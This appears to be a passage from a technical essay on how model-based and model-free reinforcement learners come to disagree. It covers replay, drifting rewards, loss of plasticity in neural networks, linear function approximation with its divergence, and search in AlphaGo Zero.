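Participants in every group moved towards B. Counting tones in the third phase reduced the shift, but 20 extra trials made up for it. So did a three-minute rest, during which participants listened to piano music. This is the most striking result for Dyna, because the rest gave participants more time but no new information about the rewards. In a simulation, Gershman and colleagues gave a Dyna agent two replays per trial without tones and one with them, and the agent showed the same general pattern.

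A simpler explanation for part of this is that participants who counted tones also learned the rewards on the green and blue screens less well. In Experiment 1, they chose the better picture on those screens in 70% of trials, compared with 84% for the other participants. But this does not explain Experiment 2, where counting tones still impaired learning with 50 trials and yet no longer reduced the shift towards B.

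Another possibility is that participants misunderstood the last phase and planned two steps ahead when they chose. The fourth experiment tested this by moving the tones to the last phase, where they should have disrupted such planning. The tones made no detectable difference, even in version 4B, where the instructions stated clearly that earnings did not depend on second-stage choices. The evidence for no effect is moderate, with the data about four times as likely under no effect as under an effect in 4A, and about five times as likely in 4B. Gershman and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out every account in which the two systems compete. A participant who worked out during the third phase that B was better, and remembered that conclusion, might also behave this way.

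Even after the shift, participants chose B only about half the time, and the averages do not show whether most people wavered or some switched completely while others did not. If the Dyna account is right, replay brought the cached values closer to those of a planner that looks two steps ahead, but the last phase rewarded only one step. A planner that took this into account would have recommended A. Because the cached value of B could not adjust to the shorter horizon, training the cache had created a conflict between the two.

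### What the brain replays

The most likely place for such training in the brain is the hippocampus. As a rat moves through a maze, hippocampal cells fire at particular places, and when it rests, they often fire again in the same order but much faster. Gershman and colleagues cite recordings from sleeping rats in which this replay coincided with activity in the ventral striatum, a region associated with reward learning. They had no direct evidence from the brain that one system was training the other.

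More recent work asks which experiences the brain should replay, since it has time for only some of them. Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, build on a theory by Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw, which gives each possible replay a priority:

priority = gain × need

The gain is how much the update would improve the agent's choices in that state. The need reflects how likely the agent is to reach the state, with less weight on visits further in the future. According to Antonov and Dayan, this rule has explained patterns of replay in rodents and people.

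Mattar and Daw assumed that the agent already knows its environment. Antonov and Dayan extend the theory to agents that are still uncertain about theirs. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between an option that it knows gives a reward 51% of the time and an unfamiliar one that it expects to give a reward 50% of the time. Under the original theory, the agent gains more by replaying the familiar option. Under the extended theory, it gains more by replaying the unfamiliar one, because trying that option might reveal that it is better, and the agent could then use this knowledge many times. Such replay could send an agent back to actions it has neglected, and so give both controllers some of the real experience they lack. So far this part of the theory rests on simulations, which Antonov and Dayan offer as predictions for future experiments.

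In both versions, the agent replays only while it is worthwhile. In one simulation it stopped after five updates because the expected benefit of another was below a set threshold. An agent like this would resolve the conflicts that are likely to affect its choices soon and leave many others unresolved. The room that the rat enters once in a thousand trials has a low need for most of that time, so the conflict there could persist despite both replay and ordinary practice.

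## What happens when the environment keeps changing?

So far, the lever and the crumb have kept the same values while the rat learned about them. If their values change from trial to trial, the controllers have no fixed table of correct values to approach. More experience then no longer guarantees a smaller error, because old experience goes out of date.

### Why the step size has to stay above zero

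Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on suit a fixed world. They make the cached value an average of all past rewards, so a reward from long ago counts as much as the latest one. Suppose the crumb is worth 0.4 for a thousand tries and then rises steadily to 0.6 over the next thousand. The average ends at only 0.45, while a cache with a fixed step size of 0.1 would end at 0.598.

A fixed step size has a cost when rewards are noisy, because the latest reward always moves the estimate, whether or not it was typical. To find the best compromise, suppose that the true value of an action takes a random step between tries, with standard deviation σ (the drift), and that each reward differs from the true value by random noise with standard deviation ε. Let U be the controller's average squared error just before a new reward arrives. The update keeps a fraction 1 − α of the old error and adds a fraction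 α of the noise, and then the true value moves again. These three contributions are independent, so their variances add:

U_new = (1 − α)² × U + α² × ε² + σ²

The error stops changing on average when U_new equals U, which happens at

U = (α²ε² + σ²) / (α × (2 − α))

Without drift, the controller can make U as small as it likes by lowering α. With drift, σ² stays in the numerator while the denominator shrinks, so lowering α too far makes the error grow without limit. In 2011, Simon and Daw, in *Environmental statistics and the trade-off between model-based and TD learning in humans*, gave the best step size and the error that remains when the controller uses it:

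α* = [σ√(σ² + 4ε²) − σ²] / (2ε²)

U* = [σ√(σ² + 4ε²) + σ²] / 2

With σ = ε = 0.1, the best step size is about 0.62 and U* is about 0.016, so the estimate is typically off by 0.13, the square root of U*. With a tenth of the drift and the same noise, the best step size is about 0.095 and the typical error is 0.03. More practice will not reduce the error in either case.

Daw and colleagues' 2005 model of the rat's two controllers assumes that the task might change, so uncertainty persists "even given infinite experience." In their simulations, each controller's uncertainty about its own values fell with training and then levelled off above zero. For entering the magazine, the cache was less certain than the planner because it makes less efficient use of the few experiences that are still relevant. For pressing the lever, which is one step further from the food, the planner was less certain because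 the extra step of search added computational noise. When the simulated rat could work for two foods with two different actions, it had less recent experience of each, and the planner remained more certain even for the lever. In this model, the more certain controller decides, so the rate of change can affect which one is in charge after long training.

### Why the controllers settle at different errors

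Simon and Daw used a very simple task to show why two controllers that follow the same moving target make different errors and so disagree. An action leads with equal probability to one of two places, A and B, whose rewards differ by d. The rewards drift, but the transition probabilities stay fixed, and the planner has already learned them.

The planner keeps separate estimates of the rewards at A and B and averages them. Its error is U* from above, if σ now stands for the effective drift of the average. The cache stores only one number for the action and learns from whichever reward it happens to get. That reward is d/2 above or below the average, so the cache has to deal with extra noise of variance d²/4, even if it could observe each reward perfectly. Adding d²/4 to ε² turns 4ε² into d² + 4ε²:

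U_MB = [σ√(σ² + 4ε²) + σ²] / 2

U_MF = [σ√(σ² + d² + 4ε²) + σ²] / 2

With σ = ε = 0.1 and d = 1, U_MB is about 0.016 and U_MF about 0.056. The best step size is 0.18 for the cache and 0.62 for the planner. The cache needs small steps to average out the randomness of landing in A or B, so it follows the drift slowly.

These are errors against the truth, but they also put a lower limit on how much the controllers disagree with each other. The cache's error is the planner's error plus the gap between the two estimates. The root-mean-square size of a sum can't exceed the sum of the root-mean-square sizes of its parts, so the gap must be at least

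√U_MF − √U_MB ≈ 0.237 − 0.127 = 0.11

If the errors of the two controllers were unrelated, the gap would be about 0.27. The actual gap is probably somewhere in between, since both controllers lag behind the same drift. The table gives the lower limit for smaller amounts of drift, with ε = 0.1 and d = 1 as before.

| Drift σ | Best step size, planner | Best step size, cache | Typical error, planner | Typical error, cache | Disagreement at least |
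|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.127 | 0.237 | 0.110 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.072 | 0.039 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 |
| 0 | shrinks to 0 | shrinks to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As long as A and B give different rewards, the limit is above zero for any amount of drift. When drift is already low, reducing it a hundredfold reduces the disagreement only about tenfold.

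This can produce choice conflicts as well. Suppose A currently yields a reward of 1 and B yields 0, and the rat could have a crumb worth 0.4 instead. The planner values the action at 0.5, so it ranks the action above the crumb. The cache also starts at 0.5, but with a step size of 0.18, two visits to B in a row lower its value to 0.41 and then 0.34, which is below the crumb's. The planner's value stays at 0.5 because B yielded the reward its model predicted. One visit to A raises the cached value to 0.46 and ends the conflict. If the rat kept trying the action, the cache would rank the crumb first roughly a quarter of the time.

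The disagreement is worse for states that the agent rarely visits, because the drift adds up between visits. If the average reward drifts by 0.01 per trial but the rat tries the action only once in a thousand trials, the reward drifts by 0.01 × √1000, or about 0.32, between tries. This raises the lower limit on the disagreement from 0.04 to 0.14.

Simon and Daw simplified the problem by treating d as fixed, although two independently drifting rewards would move closer together and further apart, and by looking at only a single step. But they found the same pattern in simulations of random tasks with eight states and two actions in each. Every learner saw the same 1,000 choices, and Simon and Daw repeated the process 5,000 times for each setting. The planner's advantage was greatest when rewards changed quickly and had little noise. With a great deal of drift or noise, both methods do badly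 and the advantage disappears.

Replay could reduce the disagreement. If a Dyna agent trains its cache on the average of A and B that its model predicts, the cached value no longer depends on the chance result of the last visit, and with enough replay it can stay close to the planner's. But when the environment keeps changing, the agent has to repeat this replay after every change, for every state where the change matters.

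### What people do when rewards drift

Simon and Daw tested their theory on people. Participants saw the top of a disc with four pairs of coloured squares around its edge. They picked the left or right square of the pair on top and received between zero and five coins. The disc then turned to another pair. Each choice led to one particular neighbouring pair 70% of the time and to each of the other three positions 10% of the time. The researchers excluded five of the 55 participants for pressing the same button on almost every trial. Each participant made 500 choices in one of 12 conditions, which combined different levels of drift and noise.

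To tell the controllers apart, the researchers worked out which recent reward each would use to judge what comes after a choice. A model-free learner would use the reward that followed the last time the participant made that choice. A planner would use the latest reward from the pair that the choice usually leads to, even if the participant had reached that pair by another route. These were different rewards on about 243 of the 500 trials, so the two methods could give different estimates throughout the experiment.

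Both kinds of reward influenced people's choices. The model-free influence was weaker in conditions with more drift (p = 0.00005), while the model-based influence did not detectably change (p = 0.50). In conditions with more noise, the model-based influence was weaker (p = 0.035) and the model-free influence did not detectably change (p = 0.32). We would expect this pattern if people rely more on planning where it has the greatest advantage.

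The evidence is stronger for drift than for noise, and each condition had only about four people. The analysis also covered only the most recent rewards, so a controller that had lowered its step size would appear to have lost influence. Simon and Daw thought this explanation unlikely, because each manipulation should change the best step size in the same direction for both controllers, but each had affected only one.

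The two-step task, the one with spaceships and aliens, uses drifting rewards for related reasons. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the original version, in which 17 participants each made 201 pairs of choices. After every trial, the chance of reward for each second-stage option took a random step with a standard deviation of 0.025, bouncing back if it reached 0.25 or 0.75. Over a hundred trials, these steps add up to a standard deviation of about 0.25, half the width of the range, so what a participant learned early on was soon of little use.

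The drift gave participants a reason to keep learning. In the usual test for rats, the food loses its appeal once, but here the value of what lay beyond the first choice changed on every trial, so the researchers could repeatedly test whether people took this into account. They also expected the constant change to keep the balance between the controllers roughly steady, and they found no significant trend towards habit during the session. In their best-fitting model, the median participant gave 61% of the weight to model-free values and 39% to model-based ones. Because the model kept this weight constant for each person, and 201 trials is a short time for a habit to form, we can't infer from this result what would happen after months of practice.

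A lasting disagreement between controllers may reduce reward very little. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated the original two-step task with agents whose weight on planning ranged from none to full. Agents that planned more earned no more reward at any of the step sizes or levels of randomness tested. The same was true in a variant where the chances of reward jumped between 20% and 70%. When they designed a version in which planning did earn more reward, people planned more.

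### Where change comes from in artificial agents

The researchers made the rewards drift in these experiments. A programmer could instead give an artificial agent a simulated world with fixed rules, but the agent's task can still keep changing.

Other learners are one source of change. Suppose a second rat gradually learns to wait by the magazine and steal the pellets. The first rat's chance of getting food after a press might fall from 100% to 50%, although the lever still works. If the second rat's behaviour stops changing, the task becomes stable and the two controllers can converge again. But the first rat may change its own behaviour in response, the second may adapt to that, and in some games this cycle never ends. In hide-and-seek, for example, the seeker can learn any fixed habit of hiding, which then gives the hider a reason to change it.

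An agent with an on-policy cache can also change its own task by changing its policy, because the values it has to learn depend on its behaviour. If the rat that mistakenly pressed the lever again on one in ten visits to S1 starts doing so on three in ten, the value of its first press falls from 0.81 to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, although nothing in the cage has changed. Q-learning doesn't have this particular problem because it is off-policy. Simon and Daw point out that a changing policy, like random transitions, adds noise that a learner has to average out.

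The world may also be too large for the agent to represent, an idea Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton call the big world hypothesis. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) write that an agent in such a world may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution, and should instead keep updating an approximate one. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) describes the same situation as a small agent in a big world, where the agent has to choose what to take in, keep and discard.

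An agent that can't store the value of every situation should keep learning even if the rules never change, because the best value to hold in memory depends on where it is. For example, a rat might live in a huge building where pressing a lever gives a reward of 1 in the east wing and 0.2 in the west. It spends hundreds of trials in one wing before wandering into the other, and it can store only one value for all levers. With shrinking step sizes, this value would settle near 0.6, which is wrong by 0.4 in both wings. With a fixed step size of 0.1, it would come within 0.05 of the correct value about 27 presses after each move and stay there until the next one.

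Lewandowski and colleagues try to make the hypothesis precise by placing the agent inside its environment, like a pattern within the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules. The environment is unlimited and the agent is a finite part of it, so the environment always has more capacity than the agent. They then define a goal called interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but much easier to predict given its past. For a version of this goal that an agent can estimate from its own prediction errors, they prove that an agent pursuing it does worse if it stops learning. An agent pursuing this goal also keeps changing its own policy, which gives it new things to learn.

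This result depends heavily on the goal. An agent that scores well only when it is learning to predict something new unsurprisingly has to keep learning, but an agent that collects food in a small fixed cage does not. The theorem describes one kind of agent that never stops learning, and doesn't show how many agents with ordinary rewards are like this. The building example suggests that some are, depending on how much they can store and how often their circumstances change.

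### When networks stop learning

The calculations so far assume that a controller can keep learning at whatever rate it needs. Artificial neural networks, which many modern agents use for both models and values, can't always do this. After long training, a network may become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. (Catastrophic forgetting is a different problem, in which a network loses what it learned earlier.) Researchers have known about loss of plasticity for more than two decades, but it became much better known in 2024, when Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues published a study of it in *Nature*. They found that it tends to appear after long training on changing data, and sooner in smaller networks. To counter it, they proposed resetting some of the network's least active units from time to time.

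If the cache loses plasticity while the world keeps drifting, its estimates will fall further behind. Loss of plasticity is more complicated than a smaller step size, but the formula for U gives a rough idea of what might happen. In the task with σ = ε = 0.1 and d = 1, lowering the cache's step size from 0.18 to 0.02 raises its typical error from 0.24 to 0.51. If the planner still learns at its best rate, the two must disagree by at least 0.38, up from 0.11. A planner whose model is a neural network could lose plasticity too, and if neither controller could learn any more, their disagreement would stay the same.

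How much of its ability to learn a network loses depends partly on how abruptly its environment changes. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, point out that most studies switch abruptly from one task to the next. In one experiment, they had a network memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, then repeatedly replaced the labels with new random ones. After 50 abrupt switches, the network's accuracy had fallen from 100% to the level of guessing. When they blended each set of labels into the next in small steps, the network kept most of its ability to learn, and with the smallest steps its accuracy stayed close to perfect. A network that tracks slowly drifting rewards may therefore do much better than the older studies suggest.

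However, abrupt change can't be the whole explanation. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on eight languages in rotation and regularly tested how quickly a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese. Models of every size, from 5 million to 314 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), eventually learned it more slowly. Three of the smaller models also slowed down when the researchers mixed all eight languages from the start, so that the training data didn't change.

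Larger models kept their plasticity for longer. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a curve in which doubling the number of parameters delays the loss of plasticity by a factor of about 1.8. The curve predicts that a model with a billion parameters, much larger than those they tested, would begin to lose plasticity after about 1.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training. The effect was fairly small in their experiments, and none of the internal changes they measured fully explained it.

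These were language models learning to predict text, with no rewards or cached values. Lewandowski and colleagues did test reinforcement learning, in an artificial setting where the agent observes only its own actions and tries to maximise its interactivity. An agent with a standard nonlinear deep network as its policy soon failed to produce any behaviour worth learning from. Agents with deep linear networks, which can represent far fewer policies, kept producing such behaviour, and larger ones did better. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied a widely used algorithm that trains a policy directly and picks actions at random around a preferred one. They found that the spread of these random actions significantly affects how much plasticity the network loses. So how an agent explores may affect how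 well it can learn later, as well as what it learns now.

### Disagreements that pass and return

When the environment keeps changing, a particular disagreement between the controllers may be very brief. With a step size of 0.18, each try removes 18% of the cache's existing error, so less than half is left after four tries and only about 2% after twenty. Meanwhile, further changes and chance outcomes add new error. Once the removal and addition of error balance, the typical error stays at 0.24, although almost none of it dates from more than twenty tries ago. The average disagreement stays constant as long as the drift and noise do.

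The disagreements in this example are transient in the sense that further learning could remove them all if the rewards stopped drifting. But the agent would have to notice that the drift had stopped and start shrinking its step sizes. If the cache kept its step size at 0.18, random variation in whether the agent lands in A or B would still leave the cache with a typical error of about 0.16.

If the drift fades, as it might when other learners settle into fixed habits, the disagreement can fade too. If the drift continues, an agent could resolve each disagreement within a few dozen trials and still have as many disagreements after a million trials as after a thousand, because new ones keep arising.

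## What happens when values can only be approximated?

The convergence proof also assumes that every action in every state has its own entry in a table. Few interesting agents have enough memory for that. Go, for example, has more than 10^170 legal positions, and no computer could store a value for each. An agent can instead use function approximation, such as a neural network, which represents values or models with fewer adjustable numbers than there are situations. Each number affects the values of many situations, so correcting one value changes others. Two controllers can therefore disagree permanently, even if the world never changes and they have unlimited data.

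### Two rooms that share an entry

Suppose a rat enters one room three times as often as another. In both rooms it can continue down a passage or stop and eat a crumb worth 0.5. Continuing is worth 1 in the first room and 0 in the second. The rooms look alike, and the cache has a single entry for continuing in either. While the rat learns, it is equally likely to continue in both rooms.

With suitable step sizes, the shared entry approaches the average of what the rat finds:

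0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75

The shared entry is above 0.5, the value of stopping, so the cache recommends continuing in both rooms. A planner that can tell the rooms apart values continuing at 1 in the first room and 0 in the second, so it recommends stopping in the second. More practice only brings the shared entry closer to 0.75, so the cache and planner still disagree in the second room. An agent that followed the cache would earn an average of 0.75 per visit, while one that followed the planner would earn 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

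The learning itself has worked correctly. With only one entry in the cache, the learner can't distinguish the two rooms from a single room where continuing gives a reward of 1 on three visits out of four, and in that room 0.75 would be correct. Hutter, Yang-Zhao and Majeed (2019), in *Conditions on Features for Temporal Difference-Like Methods to Converge*, discuss a similar pair of worlds from a textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. One world has two states and the other has three, two of which share an entry. Both produce the same sequences of descriptions and rewards with the same probabilities, so the learner couldn't tell which world it is in from any amount of this data.

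Hutter and colleagues also prove that many learning methods can reach the wrong values even when their representation could hold the right ones, and that grouping states under shared entries safely avoids this. But their guarantee assumes that the representation can hold the right values, so it doesn't apply when a state with value 1 and a state with value 0 share an entry.

In a full table, the agent's behaviour affects only how fast each entry improves, but when rooms share an entry, it also affects the value the entry settles on. If the rat entered the second room three times as often as the first, the entry would approach 0.25. The cache would then favour stopping in both rooms, and the conflict would move to the first. If the planner chose the rat's actions, the rat would hardly ever continue in the second room, so the entry would rise towards 1 and become even less accurate for that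 room.

### When both controllers use the same description

The planner in this example has a better description of the world than the cache. If it also treated the two rooms as one, its model would predict an average reward of 0.75 for continuing, and it would recommend continuing everywhere. The controllers would then agree, but both would be wrong in the second room.

*An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection* (Parr, Li and colleagues, 2008) proves a much more general version of this. Features are numbers that describe a state, such as the distance to the nearest lever. A linear value function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A linear model uses the same features to predict the immediate reward and the features of the next state. For a fixed policy, solving the cache's one-step equation gives exactly the same values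 as a planner gets by solving the best-fitting linear model.

With a single feature, the algebra is short. Let r be the weight that best predicts the reward from the feature, and p the weight that best predicts the feature's next value. The model predicts a reward of r now for each unit of the feature, p × r after one step, p² × r after two, and so on. Discounting and adding these up gives the planner's weight:

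w = r + γpr + γ²p²r + … = r / (1 − γp)

We can check this in the corridor of ten rooms with food worth 1 at the end. Suppose the only feature is 1 in every room and 0 once the walk is over, so all ten rooms look the same. On each walk, the rat takes ten steps and finds food on one of them, so r = 0.1. Nine of the ten steps lead to another room, so p = 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the planner gets

w = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.526

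In the cache, one target in ten is the food, worth 1, and the other nine are 0.9 times the stored value, w. The stored value settles where it equals its average target, so w = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × w, which again gives 0.526.

The true values range from 1 in the last room to 0.9⁹ = 0.387 in the first. If the first room also held a crumb worth 0.45, which the rat could eat instead of walking on, both controllers would make the same mistake and reject it. So approximation errors produce conflict only when the two controllers make different errors.

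The planner and the cache can also agree when the model is poor. Parr and colleagues split the error in the one-step equation into two parts, one from predicting rewards badly and one from predicting the next features badly, and note that the two can cancel. For example, suppose a corridor has two rooms with true values 0.9 and 1, and these values are the single feature. The best linear model predicts a reward of about 0.5 in the first room, where there is none, and a next value of about 0.45, when the true one is 1. With a discount of 0.9, these predictions still give the first room its correct value, since 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.45 is 0.9 after rounding. The planner and the cache both have perfect values despite the model's large errors.

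### How far the equality extends

The theorem covers the evaluation of a fixed policy. An agent can try to improve its policy by alternating between evaluating it and switching to the actions that now look best. Parr and colleagues show that the equality holds at each evaluation, but they point out that this process may never settle on one policy.

The planner's model also has to be linear. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states this restriction when it contrasts the earlier result with its own, which allows nonlinear models. Both controllers also have to give the same weight to each situation. *Planning with Expectation Models* (2019) derives one formula for learning from real experience and another for learning from the best linear model. The formulas average over situations differently, and their solutions differ in general. In the example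 with two rooms, a planner that shared the cache's single entry but had visited both rooms equally often would value continuing at 0.5 instead of 0.75. With full tables, the planner and the cache would have agreed even if they had been trained in separate cages.

Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, restate the equality for action values and bound the remaining error by 1/(1 − γ) times a combination of the errors in predicting rewards and next features. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) gives the same equality and a similar bound. If the features allow accurate predictions, both controllers' values are therefore close to the true values and to each other.

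Fujimoto and colleagues used this idea to build MR.Q, an agent that learns its features by predicting rewards and future features but never plans with those predictions. They suspect that the main benefit of learning a model is the representation it produces. MR.Q used the same settings in all 118 simulated environments and was competitive with specialised methods and with agents that use a model more directly. This success doesn't confirm the theorem in deep networks, because the exact equality no longer applies. To make the method practical, they changed the training objective and replaced the linear value function with a nonlinear one.

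### Where approximate learners end up

When the features can't represent the true values, the best possible result is the closest approximation they allow. *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) proved that a family of model-free methods with linear values converges when it learns from states in the order and proportions in which the agent meets them. The methods differ in a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, the target uses the stored value after a single step, as in the corridor. With λ = 1, it uses all the rewards that follow. For λ in between, it mixes targets that cover different numbers of steps.

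A shorter version of the work, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, states how far from the truth these methods can end up:

final error ≤ (1 − λγ) / (1 − γ) × smallest error that the features allow

The final error and the smallest possible error are both averages that give more weight to states the agent visits more often. With λ = 0, the final error can be up to 10 times the smallest possible one when γ = 0.9, and up to 100 times when γ = 0.99. With λ = 1, the two errors are always equal, so the method finds the best approximation available.

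The result in the corridor is much better than this worst case. The best single value for all ten rooms is the average of their true values, 0.651, with a typical error of 0.20. The one-step cache settles at 0.526, with a typical error of 0.23, while a cache with λ = 1 would settle at 0.651. So two caches trained on the same reward, data and features would never agree, and at most one could match the planner with the linear model.

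| Controller in the corridor | Value of walking on from the first room | Choice with a crumb worth 0.45 | Choice with a crumb worth 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, separate entry for each room | 0.387 | crumb | crumb |
| Planner, one entry for all rooms | 0.526 | walk on | crumb |
| Cache, one entry, λ = 0 | 0.526 | walk on | crumb |
| Cache, one entry, λ = 1 | 0.651 | walk on | walk on |

A lower average error doesn't guarantee better choices. With a crumb worth 0.6, the cache with λ = 1 makes the wrong choice in the first room, although its values are closer to the truth overall.

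### When the values never settle

If the agent updates states in other proportions, the values may not converge. Suppose the corridor has only two rooms and no food, so all true values are 0. The first room leads to the second, and leaving the second ends the walk. The only feature is 1 in the first room and 2 in the second, so with one weight w, the rooms' estimated values are w and 2w.

In the first room, the prediction error is 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w, so with α = 0.1 each update multiplies w by 1.08. In the second room, the error is −2w and the feature is 2, so each update multiplies w by 0.6. The rat visits each room once on a real walk, which multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6 ≈ 0.65. But if the rat updated w only in the first room, a weight of 1 would grow to about 2,200 after a hundred updates. Seven updates in the first room for every one in the second are enough to make w grow without limit.

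An agent can easily sample states more or less often than its policy visits them, for example by replaying some memories more than others or by learning off-policy. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that for any such mismatch, some task and some set of linear features will make the one-step method diverge.

In a well-known example that Leemon Baird published in 1995, the weights of linear Q-learning grow without bound. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes it, five outer states all lead to one inner state under the policy the agent is learning about, but the agent samples all six equally often. The survey attributes the divergence to what Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad: updating estimates from other estimates, off-policy learning, and function approximation. It adds that any two of the three are safe together, but this is too strong for nonlinear approximation,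 because Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear example that diverges with only two of them. They called their example somewhat contrived and didn't know whether neural networks could diverge in the same way.

Planning can diverge too. In each round of value iteration, a planner with limited features can compute new values and replace them with the closest ones its features can represent. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) compares this procedure with Q-learning in two examples where the correct weight is 0. One has a single state that leads back to itself, gives no reward and has a feature of 10. With γ = 0.9, each round of value iteration multiplies the weight by 0.9. Q-learning with α = 0.5 multiplies it by 1 − 50 + 45 = −4, so a weight of 1 becomes −4, then 16, then −64. Lowering α to 0.01 would fix this. In the other example, Q-learning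 reaches 0 in one step, while value iteration multiplies the weight by about −4 each round. Both methods have the same solution in both examples, so having the same solution doesn't ensure that both controllers reach it.

A recent result for linear Q-learning is more encouraging. In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L2*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) extend Sean Meyn's work on agents that usually favour actions with higher current values but sometimes pick one at random. The agent's rule for choosing actions scales down the effect of the weights as they grow, so that large weights don't make its behaviour change too abruptly. For suitable settings of this rule and the step sizes, Liu and colleagues prove that the average squared size of the weights falls below a fixed bound at a known rate. This doesn't contradict Baird's example, where the agent samples states in fixed proportions regardless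 of what it has learned.

Bounded weights may still be wrong and may never settle. Liu and colleagues contrast their result with Q-learning on a full table, which reaches the optimal values under a similar rule. They also cite a proof that finding the best policy can be computationally intractable even when the optimal action values are linear in the features. Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* shows that the weights of two on-policy methods also stay within a bounded region, although some may oscillate there indefinitely. Such a cache could keep moving in and out of conflict with a planner whose values had settled, even if nothing in the world changed.

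Modifying Q-learning can make it more stable. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a version with linear features that limits the size of the estimates and computes its targets from a slower-changing copy of the values. It needs on the order of 1/ε² samples for an error of ε, apart from the error due to the features themselves, which more data doesn't remove.

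### What a list of values leaves out

A planner may also learn faster because it can use facts that values can't express. Imagine a machine with ten dials, each of which moves through five positions independently of the others and gives its own reward. The total reward is the sum of these, so the value of the whole machine is the sum of ten values, and 50 numbers can represent it. A planner designed to treat the dials as independent can learn each one separately, with 25 transition probabilities per dial, or 250 in all. Without that design, it would have to consider all 5^10 combinations of positions, nearly ten million.

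A programmer could build the cache so that values add up across dials, but this wouldn't encode that the dials move independently. Cheikhi and Russo (2024), in *On the Limited Representational Power of Value Functions*, prove that any additive value function is compatible with any pattern of transitions, even one in which the dials affect one another, given suitable rewards. Any choice of values and transitions is consistent if the reward in each state equals that state's value minus the discounted average value of the next state.

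In simulations, Cheikhi and Russo compared a planner that learned each component separately with a method that solves directly for the best linear values, without incremental updates. Each component had five states, and each method learned from 1,000 steps of experience. The planner's advantage grew rapidly with the number of components. Across the five classes of problem they studied, the value-based method matched the planner in the two where the values preserved the structure of the transitions, and did much worse in the other three. One of those two was a general linear world with linear rewards, where the methods are equivalent, much as Parr and colleagues' theorem would suggest.

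Unlike the shared room entry, the missing information here prolongs the disagreement without making it permanent. The additive values are correct for the machine, and both methods should reach them with enough data. The planner's advantage also depends on the dials being independent. If some were linked, a planner that treated them as independent could stay wrong however much it practised. Cheikhi and Russo describe their examples as deliberately stylised.

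### When the planner is wrong

In the earlier examples of lasting conflict, the planner was right, but a limited model can make the planner wrong and the cache right. Suppose the planner's model stores only the most common result of each action. The faulty lever jams on one press in five, so the model always predicts a pellet and the planner values the press at 0.9. The cache has a separate entry for the press and averages over the jams, so its estimate approaches the correct value of 0.72. If the magazine holds a crumb worth 0.8, the planner recommends the lever forever, while the cache correctly recommends the crumb.

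A planner with an accurate model can still go wrong if it stops searching early and relies on cached values, as in the lever task. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, study how far such a planner should search. After two steps, for example, its estimate is

r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × (cached value of the state reached)

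Each further step multiplies the contribution of the cache's error by γ. Ten steps reduce that contribution to 35% of its original size when γ = 0.9, but only to 90% when γ = 0.99.

Suppose a hallway leads to the second of the two rooms that share an entry, and the rat can either take the hallway or eat a crumb worth 0.6 where it stands. A planner that looked one step ahead would use the cached value of continuing, 0.75, and value the hallway at 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. It would reject the crumb, in agreement with the cache. A planner that looked further would find that the best choice in the second room is to stop for 0.5. It would value the hallway at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and take the crumb, which is the better choice but conflicts with the cache.

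In Sezener and colleagues' algorithm, the agent searches further only when the expected improvement in its choice is worth the extra time. They tested it on a seven-by-seven grid where the agent had to reach one corner from the centre. With no prior experience, the agent searched almost equally in all directions, but after ten sample walks from each cell, it searched mainly towards the goal. As the cached values become more certain, the algorithm can stop searching earlier and rely more on habit.

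Skipping search when the agent is certain of a cached value saves time if that certainty is justified. But if the agent measures its uncertainty by the amount of data, thousands of visits will make it very certain of the shared value of 0.75, even though that value is wrong by 0.75 in the second room. The agent might therefore stop searching in one of the places where search would help most.

### Search and networks in games

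AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind (2017), is a useful test because it had a perfect model of the game's rules. It learned by playing against itself, starting from random play. Its neural network took a board position and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. The network alone could pick a move without looking ahead, somewhat like a model-free controller. The full program used the network to guide a search through possible continuations.

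*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) measures playing strength in Elo points, where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. The full program had a rating of 5,185 after 40 days of training. Without search, its network had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an early version that also used search. By the usual Elo formula, the gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program.

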